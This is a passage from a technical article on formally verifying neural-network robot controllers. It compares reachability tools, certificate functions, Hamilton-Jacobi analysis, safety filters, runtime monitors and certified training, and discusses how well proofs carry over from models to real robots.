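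| System | States | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA 1) | 4 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Simple car (unicycle) | 4 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
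| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved ten of twelve instances and CORA solved eight. CLIPPER's total includes four instances whose specifications do not hold, for which it only computed reachable sets. It proved six of the other eight.

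CLIPPER is much faster than the combinatorial solvers. It took just over a minute on the simple car benchmark, compared with over an hour for OvertPoly and four and a half hours for OVERTVerify. Both older tools also require ReLU controllers, so they can't handle most of the benchmarks.

The comparison with CORA is less one-sided. CORA was about six times as fast as CLIPPER on the simple car and fourteen times as fast on the second navigation task. Akinwande and colleagues suspect the wrapping effect is the cause, because CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes. The set of possible positions turns as these vehicles change heading, and an axis-aligned box around a turned set includes extra space. CORA also computed the smallest final set on six of the ten instances that at least one tool solved, while neither combinatorial solver computed the smallest set on any of them. A propagation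 tool with flexible set shapes can therefore produce tighter sets after fifty steps, even though a combinatorial method may be more precise within a single step.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A tool can also start from the unsafe states and compute which earlier states could have led there. If none of them is in the initial set, the policy is safe. Working backward has the advantage of concentrating the analysis on the states that matter for the specification.

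When disturbances act on a system, reachability analysis has to distinguish states that may reach a goal from states that must reach it. Suppose the cart halves its distance to the target in each step, a push moves it by up to 0.1 m, and the goal is to be within 0.25 m of the target after the next step. From 0.3 m away or less, the cart must reach the goal, because halving leaves at most 0.15 m and the push adds at most 0.1 m. From between 0.3 and 0.7 m away, it may reach the goal, depending on the push.

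A proof that a robot avoids the unsafe states requires a set that contains every state from which the robot may reach them. The proof remains valid if the set also includes other states. A proof that the robot reaches a goal requires a set that contains only states from which the robot must reach it, and this proof remains valid if the set omits some of those states.

Going backwards through a network is hard because many states can produce the same command. FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, has no small set of possible earlier states to search, so it starts with the whole region in which the robot operates. It solves a series of mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable among the states from which the robot could reach the target. These values define a box, which becomes the new starting region, and FABRIC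 repeats the calculation until the box hardly shrinks.

For goals, FABRIC looks for a box inside this one. Its most effective method samples states, keeps those from which the robot provably reaches the target, and fits the largest box it can among them. Because the samples only suggest a box, a forward analysis must then confirm that the robot reaches the target from every state in it.

FABRIC uses backward analysis only for the last few steps. For the simple car, it runs 47 steps forward from the initial set and 3 steps backward from the goal or the unsafe states. If the forward set at step 47 lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal, this proves that the car reaches the goal. FABRIC proves that the car avoids the unsafe states if none of the forward sets touch them and the set at step 47 contains no state that may reach them.

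Akinwande and colleagues trained policies with half as many, just as many, and twice as many neurons as the competition's controllers. The table gives the times in seconds for the policies with the same number of neurons.

| System | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe states | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Simple car | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
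| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

One forward analysis can check both parts of the specification, while FABRIC needs a separate backward run for each. The fair comparison is therefore between the first and last columns. FABRIC took less than half as long as forward analysis on the simple car but almost twice as long on attitude control. On TORA, forward analysis finished before the backward steps could help.

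On the simple car, FABRIC's speed advantage over forward analysis was greatest for the largest network. On that network, which had twice the neurons, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds and FABRIC took 793 for both parts, making it 3.7 times as fast. Neither was fast for a car with four state variables. For the two smaller networks, FABRIC was 2.2 to 2.3 times as fast as forward analysis.

The new backward methods improve greatly on older ones. For attitude control, FABRIC computed refined sets of states that may reach the unsafe region. These sets were over 2,900 times smaller in volume than those from the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP, which often ran out of time.

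### The largest closed loops with a proof

ARCH-COMP 2026 tested four tools on 12 continuous-time benchmarks, using the same hardware. The table shows the results Sasaki and colleagues report for most of these benchmarks. A number is the time in seconds for a successful proof, and a dash means the tool has no reported result.

| System | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
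| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Simple car | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | – | violated |
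| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227, reduced start set | unknown | – | – |

(CROWN-Reach's cart-pole result appears under the name "Balancing". The two navigation controllers differ in how their developers trained them.)

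The most impressive proof here is for a quadrotor whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller brings the quadrotor to the right altitude within five seconds. The six positions and velocities can each start anywhere in a range 0.8 units wide. The other six state variables, the angles and rotation rates, must all start at exactly zero, so the proof does not cover a quadrotor that starts even slightly tilted.

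JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's specification only after reducing each of the six starting ranges to 1% of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's cart-pole proof also uses a smaller start set. Each of its four ranges is 40% as wide as in the benchmark, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original volume.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The cart-pole is hard because its controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten seconds of the benchmark. If each step made the enclosure 1% too wide, the error would compound to a factor of about 145 after 500 steps, compared with 1.6 after the quadrotor's 50.

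In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. The system has only four state variables, linear equations of motion, and a controller with two layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verification to the nonlinear speed limit. The speed limit probably doesn't fully explain it, since CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably while the simulated runs appeared stable. JuliaReach succeeded after it halved the range of starting velocities in both directions.

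JuliaReach took 14 minutes to prove one double-pendulum controller safe, but only 0.4 seconds to show that the other, called "more robust", fails. For the failing controller, JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every state variable, and the pendulum left the safe set within 18 commands.

Whether a controller counts as verified also depends on the model each tool analysed. immrax assumes that the network responds continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption the single pendulum violates its specification, although three other tools proved it safe when the network issued a command every 0.05 seconds. (For attitude control, immrax's table records a violation, but the accompanying text describes a successful proof.) Discrete time changes some verdicts too. In the discrete-time versions that Akinwande and colleagues used for CLIPPER, sampled runs indicated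 that the single pendulum and two of the TORA controllers fail, and no tool, including CORA, could prove the quadrotor safe.

The aircraft benchmark tests whether a collision-avoidance system keeps two aircraft apart for every acceleration that the pilot might choose after a warning. The tools simplified this by fixing the choice in advance, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the first choice but found a violation with the second. The full specification is therefore false for that climb rate, even though the proof for the middle acceleration is correct.

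No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The benchmarks and verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. The tools mostly just got faster. For example, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took less time than the 40 minutes it had needed the year before.

### Why a network alone is easier

The sister competition, for networks outside a control loop, uses much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters, while the quadrotor's controller has roughly 9,000. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the coding assistant Claude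 Code, solved 92%.

The 94% is weak evidence about the largest networks, because almost a third of the problems concern a single sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and only 18 concern the image classifier with 138 million. Some medium-sized networks are also difficult to verify. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and on one of the six it ran out of time on 14%.

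The sets in these problems are often tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The control benchmarks use small networks. One on the stability of neural controllers uses a network with 275 parameters, and another on safety certificates uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000.

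Verifying a closed loop is also harder than verifying a network of the same size alone. The analysis has to pass through the network again for every command, so the quadrotor's three hidden layers become 150 over 50 commands, with the equations of motion in between. Each step starts from the set computed in the previous step, including any overestimate, rather than from an input set specified once. The larger set makes more units unstable, which loosens the next bound further.

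Bounds that are tight for a network alone can still be too loose to prove the control loop safe. Plain intervals bound the cart's commands exactly, between −1 and 1, while the linear bounds with slope 1/2 allow commands from −1.5 to 1.5. But when the loop is analyzed, the intervals grow to 58 m, while the linear bounds prove the cart safe because they include the fact that the command pushes against the cart's position.

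## Keeping a guarantee when the whole policy is too large to analyse

No controller in ARCH-COMP 2026 has more than a thousand neurons, while vision-language-action models have billions of parameters. No tool can yet usefully propagate a set of states through such a model for fifty commands in a row. An engineer can still prove something by reducing the calculation, for example by checking one step instead of fifty or verifying only the last piece of software before the motors. The proof then covers less or assumes more than a full analysis of the control loop would.

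### Certificate functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. For a closed loop that moves from x to g(x) in one step, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state three conditions:

- V(x*) = 0 at the target x*.
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), for some fixed κ above zero.

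If κ is 0.1, V shrinks by at least 10% in every step, so after 50 steps it is at most about 0.5% of its starting value. The last condition concerns a single step from each state, so checking it doesn't require computing all 50 steps. For the cart that halves its distance to the target in every step, V(x) = |x| satisfies all three conditions with κ = 0.5.

The conditions also have to hold over the right region. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, works on a box of states, and a robot near the edge of the box may leave it even while V is falling. They therefore choose a level ρ and prove that at least one of these statements is true of every state in the box:

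- V(x) is at least ρ, so the certificate makes no claim about this state.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

From any state in the box with V below ρ, the next state is also in the box and has a lower V, so the same argument applies at every later step. Proving the decrease over the whole box would be simpler, but it often fails because the policy may behave badly in corners outside the region.

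With disturbances, V need not fall to zero. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in each step, the robot stays in the region as long as ν/κ is no larger than ρ. For the cart with pushes of up to 0.1 m, ν/κ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the cart stays in any region that extends at least 0.2 m from the target. A cart that starts 0.2 m away moves to 0.1 m, and the worst push takes it back to 0.2 m.

A barrier function h proves that a robot stays safe without requiring it to settle anywhere. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the robot must start where it is zero or positive. In continuous time it must satisfy

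rate of change of h ≥ −α h, wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive α. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and the robot cannot cross the boundary.

A barrier function for avoiding obstacles usually has to account for the robot's stopping distance as well as its distance to the obstacle. A robot moving towards a wall at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop, so if the wall is 0.1 m away, the robot will hit it whatever it does. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the obstacle gives the barrier function h = distance − v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration. For this robot, h = −0.15 m.

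A certificate covers every state in its region and has no time limit, whereas most reachability proofs cover a fixed horizon from a small initial set. But someone has to find the certificate function. Its conditions also express only stability and safety, so they can't on their own express a requirement to visit two places in a particular order.

### Learning a certificate

An engineer can guess V for the cart. For a neural policy on a nonlinear robot, the usual approach is to train V as a second network, often together with the policy:

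1. Train both networks until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. Run a falsifier that searches for states where a condition fails. If it finds any, add them to the training data and go back to step 1.
3. Once the falsifier finds nothing, run a verifier on the whole region. If the verifier finds a violation, add it to the data and go back to step 1. If it completes a proof, stop.

This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Falsifying its conditions is easier than searching through simulated runs, because each condition involves only one step and the falsifier can follow its gradient. α,β-CROWN starts with this kind of gradient search from a large batch of states. If it finds no counterexample, it uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once,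 and the tool keeps searching them for counterexamples as they shrink.

A counterexample in this loop is weaker evidence against the policy than a failed run. It shows that V doesn't fall fast enough at some state, which rules out this V but not the policy. Training a different V for the same policy may be enough to get the guarantee.

States close to the target are hard to verify because the required decrease in V is almost zero there, and even slightly loose bounds fail to prove it. In one discrete-time example, Li and colleagues allow V to fall short of the required decrease by up to a millionth. For continuous time, they exclude a small region around the target and prove that the robot enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

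Stopping after step 2 leaves no proof, for the same reason that simulated runs prove nothing about the states between them. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function whose training had enforced the conditions only at sampled states. It overrode a simulated wheeled robot's commands whenever they appeared unsafe, yet only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. A barrier can satisfy the conditions along 99% of its boundary and still fail in most runs if most runs reach the other 1%.

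The largest robot Li and colleagues give a result for is a planar quadrotor, which engineers usually model with six state variables. A certificate removes the need to calculate over a long horizon, but the verifier still has to bound the policy over a whole region of states, so it cannot yet verify a policy with billions of parameters.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates, for every state, the safety margin that the best possible controller could guarantee. Let l(x) be the margin at state x, such as the distance to the post minus 0.5 m. With no steps left, the value of a state is V₀(x) = l(x). With k steps left, it is

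V_k(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k−1}(f(x, u, w)) ).

The command u maximises the future margin, and the disturbance w then minimises it. In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

For example, suppose a motor can move a cart by up to 0.1 m per step, the wind can move it by up to 0.2 m, and positions more than 1.2 m from the target are unsafe. Even when the motor works against it, the wind can push the cart outward by a net 0.1 m per step. With three steps left, a state's value is therefore 0.9 m minus its distance from the target (except within 0.1 m of the target). A cart that starts 0.95 m away has a value of −0.05 m, because the wind can push it to 1.05, 1.15 and then 1.25 m. A cart that starts 0.85 m away can stay safe with 0.05 m to spare.

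A negative value means that no policy, however large or well trained, can guarantee safety from that state. To verify a particular policy, the checker replaces the best command with the policy's own command. The value is then the smallest margin of any run from that state, so a single calculation gives the worst case for every starting state. The calculation avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't have to enclose the states in a box or a zonotope.

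The drawback is that the computer has to store V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables need a million points and four need 100 million. The twelve variables of a quadrotor need 10^24 points, which would fill four trillion one-terabyte disks at four bytes per point.

The policy's size matters much less than the number of state variables. If the robot knows its exact state, the calculation needs only one command per grid point, which even a large network can compute. But the calculation doesn't check the policy between grid points, so it could miss a narrow spike in the commands there. A strict proof needs bounds on the commands around each point and on the numerical error of the grid solution.

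### Robots that misjudge their own state

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this calculation to robots that act on an estimate of their state. It treats the estimation error as another disturbance and looks for the worst error within stated bounds. When the policy is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could output for any allowed error. The calculation then assumes the worst command within those bounds. This can make a safe policy look unsafe, but not the reverse.

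One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A deep network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, and their proof uses bounds on those errors in place of the network itself. This makes it possible to prove properties of a system that includes a large perception network, but the bounds come from a sample of images and may not hold for others.

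The proof succeeds with bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the measured errors. The remaining 0.32% matter because a 20-second run, at ten images per second, uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, 47% of runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error wouldn't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the original steering formula fails but passes if its gains are changed.

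In the other test case, a rover drives between obstacles in the dark to save energy. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until it switches on its headlights, which resets the errors to zero. Lin and colleagues compared a planning controller stored on a grid with a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the commands over 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. The region from which they could not guarantee safety was larger for the neural network, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds are loose.

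They also tested the planner by simulating 10,000 random runs from each grid state. This missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so a tester who stopped at that point would have had no warning that states had been missed. Unlike the simulations, the calculation shows how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. Lin and colleagues used this to build a rule for switching on the headlights only when necessary.

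One comparison tested the grid method against NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a rover controller with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the gap grew over longer horizons. Part of this gap comes from the wrapping effect, because NNV drew a new box around its set after every step. A tool with more flexible shapes might do better. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on one graphics processor. However, all these systems have only three state variables, and the longer rover study adds time as a fourth dimension.

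### Replacing the grid with a network

A neural network can replace the grid for storing the value function, as in the well-known DeepReach method. Training draws random states and times, measures how far the network's V is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Memory use then depends on the size of the network rather than on 100 to the power of the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues name learned reachability tools as a way to extend their method to larger systems.

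The result is no longer a proof, because training makes the equation hold only approximately and only at the sampled states. Even when the average error is small, V may be positive in a region where the robot can fail. Errors can also build up, since the value with three steps left depends on the value with two.

Sampling can restore a statistical guarantee. A tester draws random starts from the region the network labels safe and simulates a run from each. If every run succeeds, the zero-failure formula bounds the failure probability for starts from that region. If some fail, the tester can shrink the region, for instance by keeping only states where V is above 0.1 m, and test it again with new starts. Conformal prediction can set this threshold from recorded differences between predicted and actual results.

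The repaired guarantee is also weaker because each simulation uses one particular disturbance, while the original value function covered the worst possible one. Testers can use the disturbance that the learned V predicts to be worst, but if V is wrong, that prediction may be wrong too.

To recover a full proof, an engineer can treat the learned V as a candidate barrier function and give it to a verifier. The verifier must check the conditions at every state in the region, so the limits on certificates apply again.

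### Verifying only a small tracking controller

Many robots use a large network to plan a path and something simpler to follow it. Nath and colleagues use this division. Their planners, which include diffusion models and a vision-language model, can have millions of parameters or more. The planner produces a reference path, which then stays fixed. A small network receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path, and outputs the motor commands.

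The planner is therefore no longer part of the closed loop. Reachability analysis covers only the small network and the robot's motion along one fixed path, for every starting state in a small box and every allowed disturbance. In most of the experiments, the small network has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. When Nath and colleagues instead analysed a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons directly, the computed reachable set grew without limit, although the simulated runs stayed close together.

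The largest system is a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables. It follows a path from a diffusion model around a sphere of radius 1 m. The proof covers 100 commands over five seconds and took 36 minutes. Proofs for a planar quadcopter with six state variables took about two minutes on average. The method also works when a neural network replaces the equations of motion, but the proof then applies to that network's predictions.

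For the planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues drew 126 paths from the diffusion model. Executing them without feedback was safe for 78.5% of the paths, and using the small controller to follow them raised this to 94.4%. They report 100% for their full method, but that figure covers only paths that passed verification, while the other two cover all 126, so the improvement comes partly from discarding bad plans. With the vision-language model as planner, the small controller stayed safe in only 16% of 50 trials, because following an unsafe plan accurately doesn't make it safe.

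To retain some of the planner's variety, the method builds a library of verified paths in advance. When the robot has to move, the planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. Suppose 5% of the planner's proposals are close enough to a particular safe path to replace it. Then 60 draws give a 95% chance that the library contains a suitable substitute. (The formula is ln(1/0.05)/0.05, and it assumes that no disturbances act on the robot.)

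The robot loses the planner's ability to react during a run. If someone moves an obstacle, the old proof may no longer apply. Nath and colleagues can check a stored library against new obstacle positions in about 0.12 seconds, which helps before the robot sets off. The proof also depends on someone supplying the correct obstacles. In a test on a real wheeled robot, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned paths from a photo and a written instruction, such as to drive over a food item while avoiding other objects. The robot stayed inside the computed set, but the set would have been equally valid if the model had chosen the wrong item.

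Another of their experiments shows how to combine a proof attempt with testing. In one scenario with the planar quadcopter, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, while the computed set overlapped the obstacle straight away. The seven collisions prove that the controller fails. The overlap alone gives only the verdict "unknown", although Nath and colleagues present it as certifying that a collision is possible.

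### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each of the large policy's commands before it reaches the motors. The cart moves by half the commanded distance, pushes can shift it by up to 0.1 m, and its position limit is 1.2 m. So for a command u at position x, the filter checks that |x + 0.5u| is at most 1.1 m. If the cart is at 0.9 m and the policy commands 1 m, the next position would be 1.4 m, so the filter instead sends 0.4 m, the nearest command that passes.

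This cart never leaves the safe range, whatever the policy does and however large it is, because a safe command exists at every position within the limits. For robots with momentum, the filter needs a function that accounts for stopping distance, such as the barrier function above.

A verifier has to prove that every state in the safe set has at least one available command that satisfies the barrier condition. Li and colleagues simplify this check for robots whose equations of motion are linear in the command. If the allowed commands form a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the verifier only needs to check the corners. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function can also serve as a filter. The large policy acts freely until the value drops close to zero, and the filter then switches to the command that raises the value most.

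The certificate or the grid, rather than the policy, now limits how large the system can be. The guarantee covers safety but not the task, so a filter that keeps stopping a bad policy can leave the robot standing still. The guarantee also requires an accurate state. If the state estimate is uncertain, the filter has to satisfy a stricter condition, and Lin and colleagues point out that there may be no function that satisfies it if the error bound is too large. The learned barrier that kept only 46.4% of runs safe was also a filter, so a filter gives no guarantee until someone has verified it.

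### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the robot as it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can handle a policy of any size because it only needs signals such as the robot's state, its commands or an estimate of risk. But it can only detect trouble during a run, and cannot guarantee beforehand that none will occur.

An alarm also has to come early enough. If a robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.25 m to stop, and has a monitor that takes 0.2 seconds to respond, it will travel 0.45 m before it stops. An alarm 0.3 m from a wall is then too late, even if the monitor has correctly detected the danger. To guarantee safety, an engineer would have to prove that the alarm is raised in time for every dangerous state and that the fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over, which would in effect make the monitor a verified safety filter.

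Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine checks before deployment with a monitor during operation. They group the states in recorded runs into a small graph and estimate the probability of moving between groups. A separate network, trained on past safety costs, estimates each group's risk. A program called Storm then checks whether the graph meets requirements such as reaching the goal with at least 95% probability without entering a group labelled unsafe. If Storm finds no violation, a falsifier simulates further runs from the riskiest states. During operation, a fallback policy takes over when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They test the method on two simulated navigation tasks and insulin dosing.

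Le and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violation in the graph doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the recorded runs may have missed important transitions. Yet their statistical guarantee assumes that the graph covers everything the policy can reach, which a limited set of recordings cannot ensure. Nor does a violation in the graph prove that the policy is unsafe, although they say it does. Grouping states can join parts of different runs into a path that the robot would never follow, and the "unsafe" labels come from a learned estimate. The monitor may well prevent many failures, but its threshold relies on the same estimate.

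### Training a policy to be easier to verify

Engineers who can still retrain the policy can also make it easier to analyse. The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP 2026 tests this using two controllers with the same architecture, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A robot must avoid a square obstacle and be in the goal region after six seconds. The developers trained one controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses individual states. They trained the other on sets of states, so each update depended on the network's response to a whole set.

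CORA verified the controller trained on sets in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times as fast as the standard controller, which took 412 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues note that CORA could verify the standard controller only by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast on the controller trained on sets, and JuliaReach could not verify the standard controller at all. There is only one controller of each type, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

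Li and colleagues use the verifier's bounds during training. They divide the region into boxes and compute a lower bound on how well the certificate conditions hold in each. A box with a bound of 0.2 adds nothing to the training loss, because the condition is already proved there, while a box with a bound of −0.3 adds 0.3. Linear bounds are computed with ordinary matrix operations, so training can use their gradients to adjust the weights until the bounds rise above zero. If a box's bound stays below zero, the method splits the box and trains on the halves.

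Certified training can still include counterexamples from a falsifier. On the planar quadrotor, it produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS. According to the paper, CEGIS typically needs specially chosen initial weights, and even then the final model may be hard to verify. Certified training leaves the robot and the conditions to prove unchanged, so it extends what a verifier can handle without weakening the guarantee.

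Neither comparison measures how much the training reduces performance. Both navigation controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, so there is no loss by that standard, but the specification does not include energy use or smoothness of driving. Some loss is plausible, because training for the worst case in a set can reduce performance in typical cases.

In the example of the wheeled robot and the post, a policy that always takes the shorter side turns right from the right half of the starting square and left from the left half. A policy that always passes on the left is easier to verify because its runs don't split around the post, but some of its paths are longer. From the right edge of the square, 0.2 m off the centre line, the shortest path is about 4.19 m on the left, compared with 4.09 m on the right. Averaged over the whole square, the detour is about 2.5 cm.

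In this case the detour also removes a real failure. If the network's commands change gradually with the state, as they do with ReLU units, the robot's path changes gradually with its starting point. If such a robot passes the post on the left when it starts from one edge of the square and on the right when it starts from the other, then from some point in between it must either come too close to the post or fail to reach the goal. An average over random starts might miss this failure, and would favour the policy with the shorter paths.

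In experiments by Nath and colleagues, larger tracking controllers reproduced the expert's behaviour more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets. But the computed reachable sets grew, because the bounds loosened faster than the control improved. Limiting a network's size to make it easier to prove safe can therefore make the controller follow its path less accurately.

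## How far a result carries over from the model to the robot

A proof that no run fails applies to the equation x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(x(k)), w(k)), and a simulated run is a calculation with an equation of the same kind. Neither involves the physical robot, so how well either result carries over depends on how closely the robot follows the model. When the robot departs from the model, the two results fail in different ways.

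### How proofs and counterexamples go wrong

A proof carries over to the robot if, at every step, the robot's real next state is one the model allows for some disturbance in the stated set. The model doesn't have to predict that state exactly.

The cart that halves its distance to the target in each step provably stays within 0.2 m of the target if it starts within that distance and the pushes are at most 0.1 m. If the real pushes reach 0.15 m, a cart that starts 0.2 m away can move out to 0.25 m, then 0.275 m, and eventually almost 0.3 m. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this cart because it assumes weaker pushes. If the cart only had to stay within 1.2 m, the engineer could have allowed for pushes of up to 0.6 m in the proof, which would have covered the real ones.

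Engineers can check the bounds on the model's error by recording where the real robot goes in each step and subtracting the model's prediction. If the error stays within the bounds in 300 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds them in at most about 1% of runs. The guarantee for the physical robot is then also statistical, even though the proof covers every run of the model.

A counterexample found in simulation can be an artefact of the simulator, but a tester can check it by replaying it on the robot. If the robot fails from the same starting state in the same scene, the failure is real, however inaccurate the simulator is. A tester can't check a proof this way, because it covers infinitely many runs.

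Some simulated failures can't be replayed exactly or safely on the robot. A tester can put an obstacle in the right place but can't make the wheels slip 0.1 m to the left at second 2, and some failures would wreck the robot. If the robot succeeds in the replay, the failure may be an artefact of the simulator, or it may depend on a condition that the tester did not reproduce. It helps to simulate the failure again with slightly different starting states and friction. A failure that still occurs after these changes is more likely to be real than one with a robustness of −0.002, like those of the steam condenser.

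### Dynamics and contact

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* describes a certified linear controller that failed on a real drone. The controller has a Lyapunov proof, but the proof's model leaves out disturbances and everything nonlinear. It also supplied the first region of states for Curr-ES, the study's training method. In a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, the controller flew a course of waypoints about as well as two neural policies trained with Curr-ES. On the real quadrotor it was slower, and it failed when a powerful fan blew on the drone. Both neural policies completed the course.

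The neural policies' statistical certificates did not cover the fan either, so the policies' success is evidence for the policies but not for the certificates. The study also tested quadrotor policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same statistical test on a smaller region. None of them completed the course in the manufacturer's simulator, so the certificate did not carry over even from one simulator to another. The study concludes that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. But the final policies had also trained for longer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the longer training from that of the larger region.

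A small error in the model usually changes the path only a little in free flight, but it can reverse the outcome when there is contact. Suppose a gripper holds a 0.4 kg bottle between two fingers that each press with 5 N. The bottle stays up if the friction coefficient is at least 0.39. If the simulator uses 0.45 but the real bottle is damp and has a coefficient of 0.35, a lift that always succeeds in simulation will always fail on the robot.

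*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) measures how much such details matter, using the correlation r between simulated and real success rates. An r of 1 means the two rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For threading a rope, a standard simulator reached only 0.24. The study's own simulator, which builds its scenes from photographs, reached 0.83 without tuned physics and 0.71 without colours matched to the real camera, so colour mattered more than physics. The same was true for pushing a T-shaped block (0.91 without tuned physics, 0.53 without matched colours). For packing a soft toy, physics mattered more (0.69 without tuned physics, 0.81 without matched colours).

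### Sensing

If a policy works from camera images, a proof has to cover every image the camera may produce, and there is no accepted formal description of that set. Verification tools can handle a box around one image, in which each pixel may vary by up to a fixed amount. Such a box describes sensor noise reasonably well but not a camera that moves. If the image shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a black post on a white floor can jump from black to white. A box that allows this has to let every edge pixel take any value, so it also contains images in which the post has a different shape.

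Another option is to describe the images with a renderer, whose inputs are the positions of the robot, the objects and the lamps. A proof then covers every image the renderer can draw, but not effects it leaves out, such as a reflection or a dirty lens. The third option is to leave out the images and bound the error of the state estimate, as Lin and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, but the proof then depends on a sample of images.

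### Timing

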